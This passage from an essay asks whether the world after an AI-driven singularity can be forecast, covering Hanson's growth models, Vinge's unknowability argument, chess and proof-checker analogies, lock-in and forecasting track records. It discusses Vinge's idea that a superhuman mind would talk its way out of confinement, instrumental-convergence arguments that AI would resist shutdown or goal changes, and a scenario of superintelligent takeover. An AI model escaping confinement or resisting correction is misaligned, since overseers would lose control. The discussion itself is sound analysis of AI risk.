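The narrow range is misleading, because it comes from only three ratios and one way of combining the modes. A version of the model with four modes fits almost as well and gives a doubling time from 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced an earlier version of the paper, gave a range of one month to four years. The predicted date of the next mode varies even more, from 1963 to 2162 depending on the method. Hanson is suitably cautious in the abstract of another version, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

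Hanson also tested the models on data that ended in 1900. The three-mode version gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but it put the switch from farming to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that growth rates were more reliable than dates. Later growth makes even the rates doubtful. With Hanson's constants, the three-mode model implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, as its doubling time fell toward 6.3 years, but output only doubled. The four-mode version implies growth of about 2.4-fold, which is closer.

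It is also unclear whether separate modes exist. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could be a new mode or a result of continuous acceleration. Still, Hanson's forecast covers the period after a transition and is specific enough to be proved wrong. He predicted how fast the new economy would grow and expected that growth to reach physical limits within a few decades. Even if the economy doubled only every two years, twenty doublings would take forty years. The forecast does not cover what such an economy would produce or who would run it.

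### Too fast to follow

An economy that doubles every two weeks raises the question of whether change can be too fast to forecast, even if growth never becomes infinite. Yakovenko compares the pace of population growth with a human lifetime. Ten thousand years ago, population took about 2,800 years to grow 2.7-fold, so people hardly noticed any trend. On the corrected curve, that time has fallen to as little as 64 years, less than many people's lifetimes. This makes change harder to live through, but not necessarily harder to forecast. Engineers predict air pressure very accurately, even though each molecule of air collides with others billions of times a second, far too fast for anyone to follow.

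Faster change reduces how many years ahead a forecast can reach. If someone can foresee the next n major developments, and r of them happen each year, the forecast reaches n/r years ahead. If r rises tenfold, it reaches only a tenth as many years ahead but still covers n developments. For example, in Korotayev's fit to the milestones, each one arrives about halfway between the previous one and the singular date, so the next three take up about seven-eighths of the remaining time.

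| Years before the singular date | Years until three more milestones have happened |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,750 |
| 200 | 175 |
| 20 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 |

However many milestones someone can foresee, the last of them falls before the singular date, because the curve fits infinitely many into the remaining time. This is the only version of the argument from speed that puts an absolute barrier at that date, and it again relies on the number of milestones being infinite. If milestones never came faster than one every five years, someone who could foresee three of them would see about 15 years ahead, so a forecast made three years before the singular date could reach about 12 years past it.

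The number of foreseeable developments can also fall because forecasting takes time. If preparing a forecast takes D years, r·D developments happen before it is ready, and only n − r·D remain. Suppose n is ten and preparation takes a year. When the forecast appears, nine developments are still to come at a rate of one a year, five at five a year, and none at ten a year. Something like this happened to Grace's survey of December 2024, whose forecast about famous mathematics problems was published in the same month that AI apparently solved one. AI could probably speed up forecasting too, so the loss depends on whether forecasting keeps pace with events.

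A larger difficulty is that things speed up unevenly. If everything happened ten times faster, the same events would still happen in the same order. But AI could speed up software far more than chip-making, and it would not make children grow up any sooner. Developments that used to arrive together may then arrive far apart, and the order of past developments becomes a poor guide to future ones. This does reduce the number of developments people can foresee, at least where fast and slow processes interact. Forecasts of the slow processes alone lose much less reach, whether measured in years or in developments.

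Speed sometimes makes the later state easier to forecast than the path to it. Johansen and Sornette mention a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised equation, the coin goes round faster and faster, infinitely many times in a finite period. In reality, friction stops it. Nobody can follow the last few turns by eye, but everyone knows the coin will end up flat. If Hanson is right that very fast growth would reach physical limits within decades, a forecast of the economy's size a century later would depend more on those limits than on the order of inventions along the way. The limits would not determine what anyone did with the available energy and materials.

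## Whether people can predict minds more capable than their own

Vinge expected minds that people could not understand to take over decisions about how to use the available energy and materials. That would limit prediction even if growth were slow and finite.

The idea came partly from Vinge's work as a novelist. In the 1993 essay, Vinge described science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now even stories about empires spanning a few planets seemed to lie behind the wall. The argument has three premises:

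1. The transition creates minds far more capable than ours.
2. Those minds determine what happens afterwards.
3. People cannot model minds far more capable than their own.

If all three are true, nobody can say what happens afterwards. Vinge once said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", in a remark that Elon University reproduces from the writer Kevin Kelly.

Whether people can predict a more capable mind depends largely on how it is more capable. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs very fast, which would not be especially mysterious. Vinge even predicted that such a mind would eventually talk its way out of confinement, since a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has over 2,700 years of thinking time for each of their days. "Strong superhumanity" means a different kind of mind. Running a dog's mind at high speed for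 a thousand years would probably not produce one human insight, and Vinge thought strongly superhuman minds might be as far from us as we are from dogs. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, or expand and shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. Vinge admitted that these ideas rested only on analogies.

### The 1998 exchange

Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, collected the fullest early criticism of this argument. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to them. A two-week email discussion, open to anyone, followed that September. The critics mostly accepted that machines could equal humans, which Vinge was used to hearing people doubt, but they disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

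Some critics also questioned whether minds more capable than ours would arrive quickly. The philosopher Max More thought that fast human-level AI would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people. He argued that human researchers already divide hard problems among thousands of minds and had not produced a smarter one. More expected large improvements in intelligence to take years, decades or even centuries, "a Surge, not a Singularity". This slower pace would postpone Vinge's conclusion without refuting it, but people could study each generation of minds before the next one arrived. Hanson argued that most people would agree our descendants in a billion years may be hard to imagine, and that Vinge's claim is radical because it puts the same change within a few years.

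Vinge described a future in which the singularity fails to happen because the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software's effectiveness, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. Vinge also described a sign that the singularity was probably coming, which was engineers starting to get results from powerful hardware with non-deterministic, biological methods. In ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems might then best be described in biological terms. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, had their breakthrough fourteen years later. It was a good forecast of the approach to the singularity, but it didn't cover what comes after.

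The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman minds would run everything. He argued that very intelligent people often have no wish to rule, and that bacteria have as good a claim as humans to be the dominant form of life on Earth. If the new minds wanted different things from us, parts of human life might remain as predictable as before. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, but worried that second-rate superhumans would stay behind. The example of bacteria is less reassuring than Nielsen made it sound, because people have changed their world a great deal with antibiotics and sewers without ever setting out to rule them. Even if superhuman minds were indifferent to us, anyone forecasting human affairs would still have to predict the side effects of what those minds did.

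Hanson's own comment addressed Vinge's comparison of people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. Goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language and logic, and even a very limited computer can work through almost any explanation spelled out in enough detail. Groups also understand and manage things that no single member could. Hanson therefore thought our view of the future fades gradually into a fog of possibilities rather than stopping at a wall.

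This is convincing about explanation but less so about forecasting. A student can follow a proof that she would never have found. In the same way, people might understand a superhuman plan once someone explained it, but be unable to work it out beforehand.

Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, gave a better argument for forecasters. An insect understands nothing, but its behaviour contains a rough model of the world that includes people. Butterflies treat a human as a large animal to avoid, which is usually right, and lice and cockroaches thrive around us. These insects predict humans at the coarse level of detail that matters to them, and we might be able to predict our successors in the same way. However, Finney's examples are all insects that survived. Many others had equally good models that failed when people changed their habitat, for example by draining a marsh,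 and those that adapted had many generations to do it.

Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in philosophy, pointed out that if nothing could be predicted, people would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they could not foresee the effects of their actions. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several superintelligences competed, economics would explain some of what they did. He also expected a superintelligence to keep the values its creators gave it, so someone who knew those values would know what it was trying to achieve. Bostrom allowed that the creators could make a serious mistake and build, for example, a machine that turned the universe into park benches.

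### What Vinge conceded

Vinge replied with a milder version of the claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson and increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the part of a superhuman that is self-aware and makes decisions might be no deeper than a person. Its advantage would be an extraordinary intuition, fed by vast processing outside its awareness, much as people depend on processes they never notice.

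Hanson inferred from this that Vinge "does not literally mean" that the world after the singularity is unknowable. That reading was a little generous, because Vinge wrote in the same reply that he still intuitively favoured the strong version of the claim. Vinge seems to have gone on believing the strong claim, though he could defend only the mild one. Nine days later, Hanson stopped trying to define the idea precisely and concluded that it amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

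Vinge speculated about life after the singularity even though he also described an opaque wall across the future. He wrote that if the transition were slow, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death. In *The Stars Are Not Too Far*, Vinge (2011) made a quite specific prediction that after the singularity AIs could travel between the stars in ships the size of a soda can, pushed by almost ordinary lasers.

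### Knowing who wins without knowing the moves

A chess player much weaker than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can't always predict its next move. If she could, she could play those moves herself and would be as strong as Deep Blue. So she must get some important moves wrong. This argument is behind the strong claim of Yudkowsky's event-horizon school, and it is sound. But it doesn't show that she gets most moves wrong, since many are forced, and it has no bearing on predictions about anything except moves.

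(In principle, someone could work out Deep Blue's moves by following its program on paper. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second a three-minute move would take over 1,100 years. And the person with the paper would then be playing at Deep Blue's strength, only slowly.)

The weaker player can still predict the result. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would steer the game towards winning positions. *Vingean uncertainty* describes how greater intelligence makes us less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of where they will lead. The standard chess rating formula predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 91%, counting draws as half, and that one rated 800 points above will score about 99%. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a passenger in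 a friend's car in a strange city, who cannot guess the turns but knows that the car will reach the airport.

A simple model shows how an agent's success can become easier to predict as its choice becomes harder to predict. Suppose the agent considers n options, each independently and equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 for its goal, and takes the best. The best option is worth less than x only if all n are, so the probability of that is x^n. The best option's average value is therefore n/(n + 1), and 95% of the time it is worth more than 0.05^(1/n). An observer who can't tell the options apart has a 1 in n chance of naming the one the agent chooses.

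| Options the agent considers | Observer's chance of naming the choice | Average value of the result | Value it exceeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The last two columns are useful only to an observer who knows the agent's goal. If the observer assumes an unrelated goal, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on the observer's scale, however many options the agent considers. More intelligence therefore doesn't make the agent easier to predict. Even an observer who knows the goal can predict only how well the agent will do, not what the outcome will look like, because very different options can have the same value.

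The observer also has to know that the agent is strong enough to win. A novice can predict that Deep Blue will beat her, but not which of two equally strong computers will win. Chess also has rules that limit the possible moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article from a website of technical explanations, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over. Nobody has a list of the possible moves for a superhuman mind acting in the world.

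A superhuman mind would have the same difficulty predicting its own successor. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an agent that builds a more capable one has to approve the design without knowing exactly what it will do. If minds could predict nothing about more capable ones, they could not expect their successors to serve their goals, and a careful mind would have good reason not to build one. Total unpredictability would make a long chain of self-improving minds unlikely, unless those minds were reckless.

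### A proof whose steps nobody foresaw

An example from mathematics came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter *Understanding AI*, reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 24 years to read it. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean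 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Anyone who trusts the proof checker Lean can predict years in advance that if it accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the proof will be correct, however clever its author. They don't need any insight into the author's mind to predict this. To predict the steps of the proof, though, they would have to prove the hypothesis themselves.

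People could not predict when a proof would come. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the researchers in Grace's latest survey expected AI to solve a famous problem of that kind in about 2054. They knew the goal exactly but misjudged how soon machines would be able to reach it. Forecasters also have an unusual advantage in mathematics, which has a clear test of success. Vinge suggested in 1998 that after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal that they can state and whose success they can measure objectively. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was such a goal. But no proof checker like Lean can determine whether a society has turned out well, or even what its most powerful members were trying to do.

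Progress in language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 had already led some people to reassess the event-horizon school. One retrospective ranked it as one of the more accurate of Yudkowsky's three schools because the world was becoming strange without a sudden runaway. Critics answered that the singularity hadn't happened, so there could be no retrospective on it. Some company leaders think it has started. Sam Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year.

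The school's modest claim, that the future would be stranger than most science fiction, looks more plausible than it did in 2007. The strong claim remains untested because current AI surpasses people at some things and not at others. But if Altman and Clark are right about the date, there is already some evidence against the strong claim, since people have kept making forecasts about AI during 2026 and some of those forecasts have been right.

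### What physics rules out

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepted that it is hard to see past the Singularity's event horizon but thought people could still draw some conclusions about what lies beyond it. He pointed out that physicists have worked out many properties of black holes even though nobody has been inside one. They could do this because they had a theory they had tested elsewhere. Forecasters likewise need knowledge that would still hold after the transition, and physics is the safest candidate.

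Nothing that leaves Earth in 2050 can be more than 150 light-years away in 2200, however intelligent its builder. This firm prediction about the world after a transition requires no model of any mind. People can also discover new limits before more capable machines exist. Nielsen cited a 1982 proof, using only physics from the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. He also mentioned Succinct Circuit Value, a computer science problem that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently. Both examples count against Vinge's idea that every measurable goal would be attainable.

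Some limits on prediction apply to any mind, however capable. AI Impacts analyzed a simplified pinball machine in which each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks the ball is hitting. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, and no mind can usefully measure more finely than an atom. Limits of this kind do not show that intelligence has a ceiling, although *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* mentions authors who conclude that they do. A good pinball player cannot predict 12 bounces either, but can still influence where the ball goes by using the flippers.

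Physical limits allow too much to narrow predictions about more capable minds by much. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, could power at most 6 × 10^37 erasures a second. If one human brain does 10^15 operations a second, eight billion do about 10^25. Even if every operation erased one bit, the limit would be trillions of times that total, and computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed it.

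A sceptic can also reply that better minds may discover better physics, since people have been wrong about limits before. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know what stars are made of, and about 25 years later scientists began to work it out from starlight. But Comte was guessing about methods, and no law of physics supported him. Limits that follow from well-tested laws have a much better record. Forecasters can rely on them for upper bounds on speed, energy and computation, though not for predicting what will happen below those bounds.

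### Competition and selection

Competition can make an outcome predictable even when the individual competitors are not. Suppose an economy doubles every month and one kind of agent grows 10% faster than the rest, doubling 1.1 times a month. That kind's share of all resources would rise from 1% to 99% in about 11 years. A forecaster who knows which traits make agents grow faster can therefore predict what most agents will eventually be like without knowing how any of them thinks.

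Hanson used this reasoning in *The Age of Em* (2016), the most detailed forecast of a world after a transition. An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Because owners can copy ems cheaply, competition pushes wages down to about the cost of running one. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people, and they work in cities densely packed with hardware. The economy doubles about once a month, close to the rate Hanson expected from his growth modes, and the whole era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

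Hanson could go into this detail because ems have human minds, so he could start from what economists and psychologists know about people and then change the costs and speeds. By Vinge's definition, ems are only weakly superhuman, so the book doesn't address the hardest part of Vinge's argument. It also assumes that emulations come before other kinds of human-level AI. Since 2016, AI that learns from text and practice has advanced a great deal, while nobody is close to emulating a human brain.

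Selection might also stop. In July 1998, Hanson discussed the singularity with a correspondent who was unsure whether Darwinian selection would still apply to superintelligent minds. This doubt is reasonable because selection requires many competitors, differences between them and enough time to act. A single dominant power, which Bostrom thought quite likely, would have no rivals, and several powers could agree not to compete. If competition continues, it supports forecasts about wages, growth and resource use. It is much less useful for predicting culture or individual behaviour, since selection has produced organisms as different as whales and bacteria.

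### Goals that almost any agent would have

Predicting the result of a stronger agent's actions requires knowing its goal, which may be the hardest thing to find out. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) suggest a way around this problem, because some things are useful for almost any final goal. A machine that wants to make park benches, one that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to protect forests would all do better if they had more energy and computers and if nobody switched them off or changed their goals. A forecaster could then expect a machine to seek these things without knowing which of the three goals it had.

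Bostrom's prediction of expansion into space combines this idea with physics. Other stars have matter and energy that could be useful for nearly any large goal, and the speed of light limits how fast anyone can reach them.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this reasoning by asking what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, keep more choices open and preserve their own desires, but he found no tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the support for Bostrom's worries was weak at best. Real AI systems also don't have random desires. Developers might build one that wants to finish a small task efficiently and stop, or one that treats human instructions as final, and such a system would have little reason to acquire more resources.

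The argument is strongest for agents with large, open-ended goals. Even for these agents, a forecaster can use it to predict the general direction of their behavior, but not how far they will go or when. A forecaster could expect the bench maker to gather resources and resist interference, but would have to know its final goal to predict that it would then make benches.

### Values that last

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom also suggested that the future might contain a small number of "tracks". Once on a track, events would move towards whatever state best satisfied the values in control, and stay there. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how this could happen. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions and perhaps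 trillions of years.

Human institutions drift from their original values because their members die, change their minds and misread the founders. An institution staffed by AGI systems could avoid much of this. It could store its values digitally, keep many copies and compare them regularly. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, a majority is corrupted about once in 100,000 checks. With nine copies, that happens about once in 80 million checks. The institution could also store the original minds and consult them whenever the meaning of an old rule was in doubt.

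Surviving that long is harder for an institution than remembering. An institution with a 1% risk of collapse per century has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a risk of around 1 in 14,000 per century. Finnveden and colleagues thought a dominant institution could manage this, because it would have no serious rivals and could spread out so that no natural disaster would destroy it. They treated this as feasible rather than inevitable, since the institution would first need to become dominant and its founders might decide to leave room for later changes of mind.

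If lock-in did happen, it would reverse the usual rule that forecasts become less accurate further into the future. The decades around the transition might be chaotic, while the thousandth century after it could closely resemble the nine-hundredth. This would help people living just after the lock-in far more than it helps us. If ten sets of values had equal chances of winning, someone today who picked one would have a 90% chance of being wrong about the next million years, while someone who saw which one had won could predict them with near certainty.

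Knowing which values will win out would still leave much about the future unknown. Bostrom noted that even if we knew the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible, we might not be able to work out which physical arrangement would achieve that or imagine what living in it would be like.

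## How far ahead forecasts and scenarios have been reliable

People forecast badly even in ordinary decades, when there are no superhuman minds to account for. If nobody can see 25 years ahead in normal times, a transition to superhuman intelligence would make the future little harder to predict, and Vinge's wall is only a more dramatic version of a limit we already have. To judge whether a transition would create a special limit, we need to know how reliable forecasts have been without one.

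"Reliable" can mean several things. A forecaster is *calibrated* if her probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely occur. A set of scenarios has good *coverage* if it contains something close to what happens. Forecasts and scenarios are *useful* if they help people make better decisions. Someone who gives the average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A scenario, like a fire drill, can be useful even if the event it prepares people for never happens.

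### Twenty-five years ahead

Researchers can score very few past long-range forecasts for accuracy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past exercises that reached at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so a record of 50% correct could reflect good judgement or gross overconfidence. Hardly anyone had compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the trend. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. For example, it is unclear whether a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else would fulfil a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

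Some precise forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection were close. One from 1980 put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4% too high, while von Foerster's formula gave 7 billion. Another, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But Muehlhauser chose these forecasts as examples of clear wording, so they don't show how accurate such forecasts usually are.

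The best evidence comes from a small side project of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. They spent roughly a minute on each country.

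The table shows the results at 25 years. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Question | Forecasters | Average probability, events that happened | Average probability, events that didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
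| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
| New nuclear powers | Others | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Border changes | Specialists | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Border changes | Others | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |

Someone who knew beforehand how many of these changes would happen, but not which ones, would have scored 0.10 on nuclear powers and 0.17 on borders. All four groups beat that, so their forecasts contained real information a quarter of a century ahead. They were also well calibrated. Across all three periods, their probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about five percentage points. (This is less impressive than it sounds, because 65% of all the answers were zero and most of those were easy.)

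The study is weak evidence about forecasting in general. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every new nuclear power in the data, so the specialists' success consisted of identifying three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that the specialists' lead on nuclear weapons grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, but says that most of the questions were probably easy.

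A forecasting record built up in a calm period favours whoever thought upheaval least likely, so past scores can mislead anyone judging forecasts of a transition. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for everyone else. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. The same effect may partly explain why superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than other groups did.

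Sceptics about long-range forecasting can dismiss the whole study as having asked easy questions in a calm period. Tetlock and colleagues report the opposing reply that giving a good record no weight implies absolute certainty that an "abrupt discontinuity" has made the past uninformative. This reply is somewhat persuasive even against Vinge, who predicted such a discontinuity, because someone who is 60% sure of one should still use past patterns for the 40% chance that it doesn't happen.

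### Dated predictions about technology

Technology usually changes faster than borders, and forecasts of it have been less accurate. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computers and communications had.

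In a 1999 book, Kurzweil made predictions for both 2009 and 2019, so his accuracy can be compared at ten and twenty years ahead. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers judged 42% of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group put these figures at 30% and 57%. When 34 volunteers later judged 105 predictions for 2019, they found 24% true or weakly true and 65% false or weakly false. This is a large drop in accuracy, although different people judged the two sets. Some of the failed predictions may only have been early. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019, and both probably were in 2020 because of the pandemic.

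Kurzweil claimed that 127 of his 147 predictions, or 86%, were correct. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list of predictions behind one article that repeated this figure and got 7%. Scores that far apart mostly reflect how generously each grader read the predictions. Luu's explanation of the errors is more useful than his score. He says Kurzweil assumed that almost everything would improve exponentially, including things that weren't improving that way. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

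Other graders have rated futurists more favorably. Holden Karnofsky commissioned a review of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, chosen because they had thought hard about technology and weren't famous for being right. The resulting essay is titled *The track record of futurists seems fine*.

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate how fast events are moving relative to their scenario, rather than marking each prediction right or wrong. In February 2026 they put the pace at about 65%, meaning that a development that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. By July they had raised this to about 75%. After METR's study of Anthropic in November, Lifland and colleagues revised their assessment again, calculating that AI was already speeding up research by an amount the scenario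 had not expected until five months later.

Using a single figure for pace means assuming that history is following the same path at a different speed. The figure also depends on what the graders compare. METR's time horizons were rising at 1.04 times the scenario's pace when measured against one curve from the group's original model, but at only 0.66 times when measured against the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

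MIT Technology Review checked the "AI 2027" scenario and found it largely right about revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, coding and hacking, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026). The scenario was much less accurate about society. The predicted 30% rise in the stock market and 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington had not happened. Forecasters who know what a machine will be able to do still have to guess how people will use it, as Kurzweil's prediction about remote meetings also showed.

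The correct predictions in *AI 2027* come from its opening chapters, and the independent *AI 2027 tracker* has a category for predictions that are "Not Yet Testable". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) likewise lists as pending the intelligence explosion that Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecast for 2027–29. Forecasting frontier AI has been difficult even a year ahead. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought she had been wrong, though Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes the case as more ambiguous than it first appeared.

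So a forecast 25 years ahead can be reasonable for nuclear proliferation but hopeless for software. If a transition speeds up things that used to change slowly, forecasts of them should become unreliable in the same way technology forecasts already are. That would bring the ordinary limit on forecasting closer, but a limit special to the transition would require forecasting to fail in some further way.

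### What people foresaw of the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the nearest thing to a test of whether people can foresee what lies beyond a transition. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines began operating. Smith knew Watt and explained how specialised workers and wider markets make a country richer. But he expected growth to stop once a country had all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed, leaving wages and profits low.

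Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would always keep most people poor, as in Kremer's model. His argument described the previous several thousand years well but was already starting to fail in Britain. The population of England and Wales grew from about 9 million in 1801 to 18 million in 1851, and average wages did not collapse. The historian E. A. Wrigley argues that the economists of the time correctly understood an economy that got its food, fuel and materials from the land, but did not see that coal was freeing Britain from its dependence on land.

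Less careful writers did better. Erasmus Darwin, a doctor and poet, wrote in 1791 that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car". Steamboats and railways followed within a few decades, but the steam-powered flying chariots he also expected did not. The Marquis de Condorcet, hiding from arrest during the French Revolution, predicted longer lives, more productive farms and equal rights for women. He also predicted, wrongly, that war would disappear. He thought people would choose to have fewer children before their numbers outran the food supply. Malthus wrote partly to refute him, but Condorcet had foreseen the fall in birth rates that later kept population from following von Foerster's curve.

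In 1830, the historian Thomas Macaulay forecast what Britain and Ireland would be like a century later. He described fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his day, with machines in every house that worked on principles not yet discovered. The islands had about 24 million people at the time and about 49 million in 1931. Macaulay got details wrong, predicting that people would travel only by steam and farm the top of Ben Nevis.

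We remember these passages because they came true, and nobody has scored the thousands that didn't. A reader in 1800 had no good way to tell that Condorcet was right about births and wrong about war. If she had followed the most respected theory, she would have sided with Malthus. Judged by the three meanings of reliability, the period's writers together had fair coverage of the broad results, showed no sign of calibration, and all missed enormous consequences, such as industrialised world wars and a warming climate.

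The Industrial Revolution is mixed evidence for the claim that a transition breaks every regularity. The best-established regularity, the link between better harvests and more people, broke. Others survived, and economists still use Smith's account of specialisation. The Industrial Revolution is also too easy a test, for two reasons. It took generations, so Macaulay could look back on half a century of change that Smith had never seen. People also remained in charge throughout, whereas Vinge's argument depends on their being replaced.

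### Where official scenarios stop

Official AI scenarios mostly end in 2030. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, published in 2026, considers what happens if AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The outcomes range from a plateau near today's abilities to systems that broadly surpass people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which about a hundred experts wrote with the backing of some thirty governments, also looks ahead to 2030. Britain's Government Office for Science chose the same year for its 2023 scenarios. In one of them, a company launches what appears to be AGI shortly before the scenario ends.

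The reasons for this short horizon are probably more practical than philosophical. Trends in chips, data and investment give some guidance for about five years, and ministers want advice on decisions they face now. The OECD's range for how capable AI might be in 2030 is so wide that almost any outcome falls inside it. Its scenarios give much less guidance on what a society with the most capable systems would be like. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the last years of such scenarios come after the transition.

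*AI 2027* does continue past that point, with one ending where countries negotiate a slowdown and another where a superintelligence kills everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy but acknowledged that they were describing one of many possible futures. Detail makes a scenario easier to check but also very likely to be wrong somewhere, because a story with twenty steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 12% chance of happening as told.

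Defenders of scenarios often answer that they are meant to improve decisions, not to come true. The standard success story is Shell, whose planners had described an oil crisis before the one in 1973. Phadnis et al. (2017) found only three experiments in the literature on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, all of them on students. Two tested the effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, with 252 management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios made choices depend less on the problem's wording. The students also rated their own decisions as better, though self-ratings don't show that the decisions actually were better.

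MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (2016) describes a workshop where working executives stayed as confident as before but often changed their choices, usually to more flexible ones. Flexibility seems a sensible response to a future that nobody can forecast, but the study did not measure how those choices turned out.

### Planning past the transition with conditional claims

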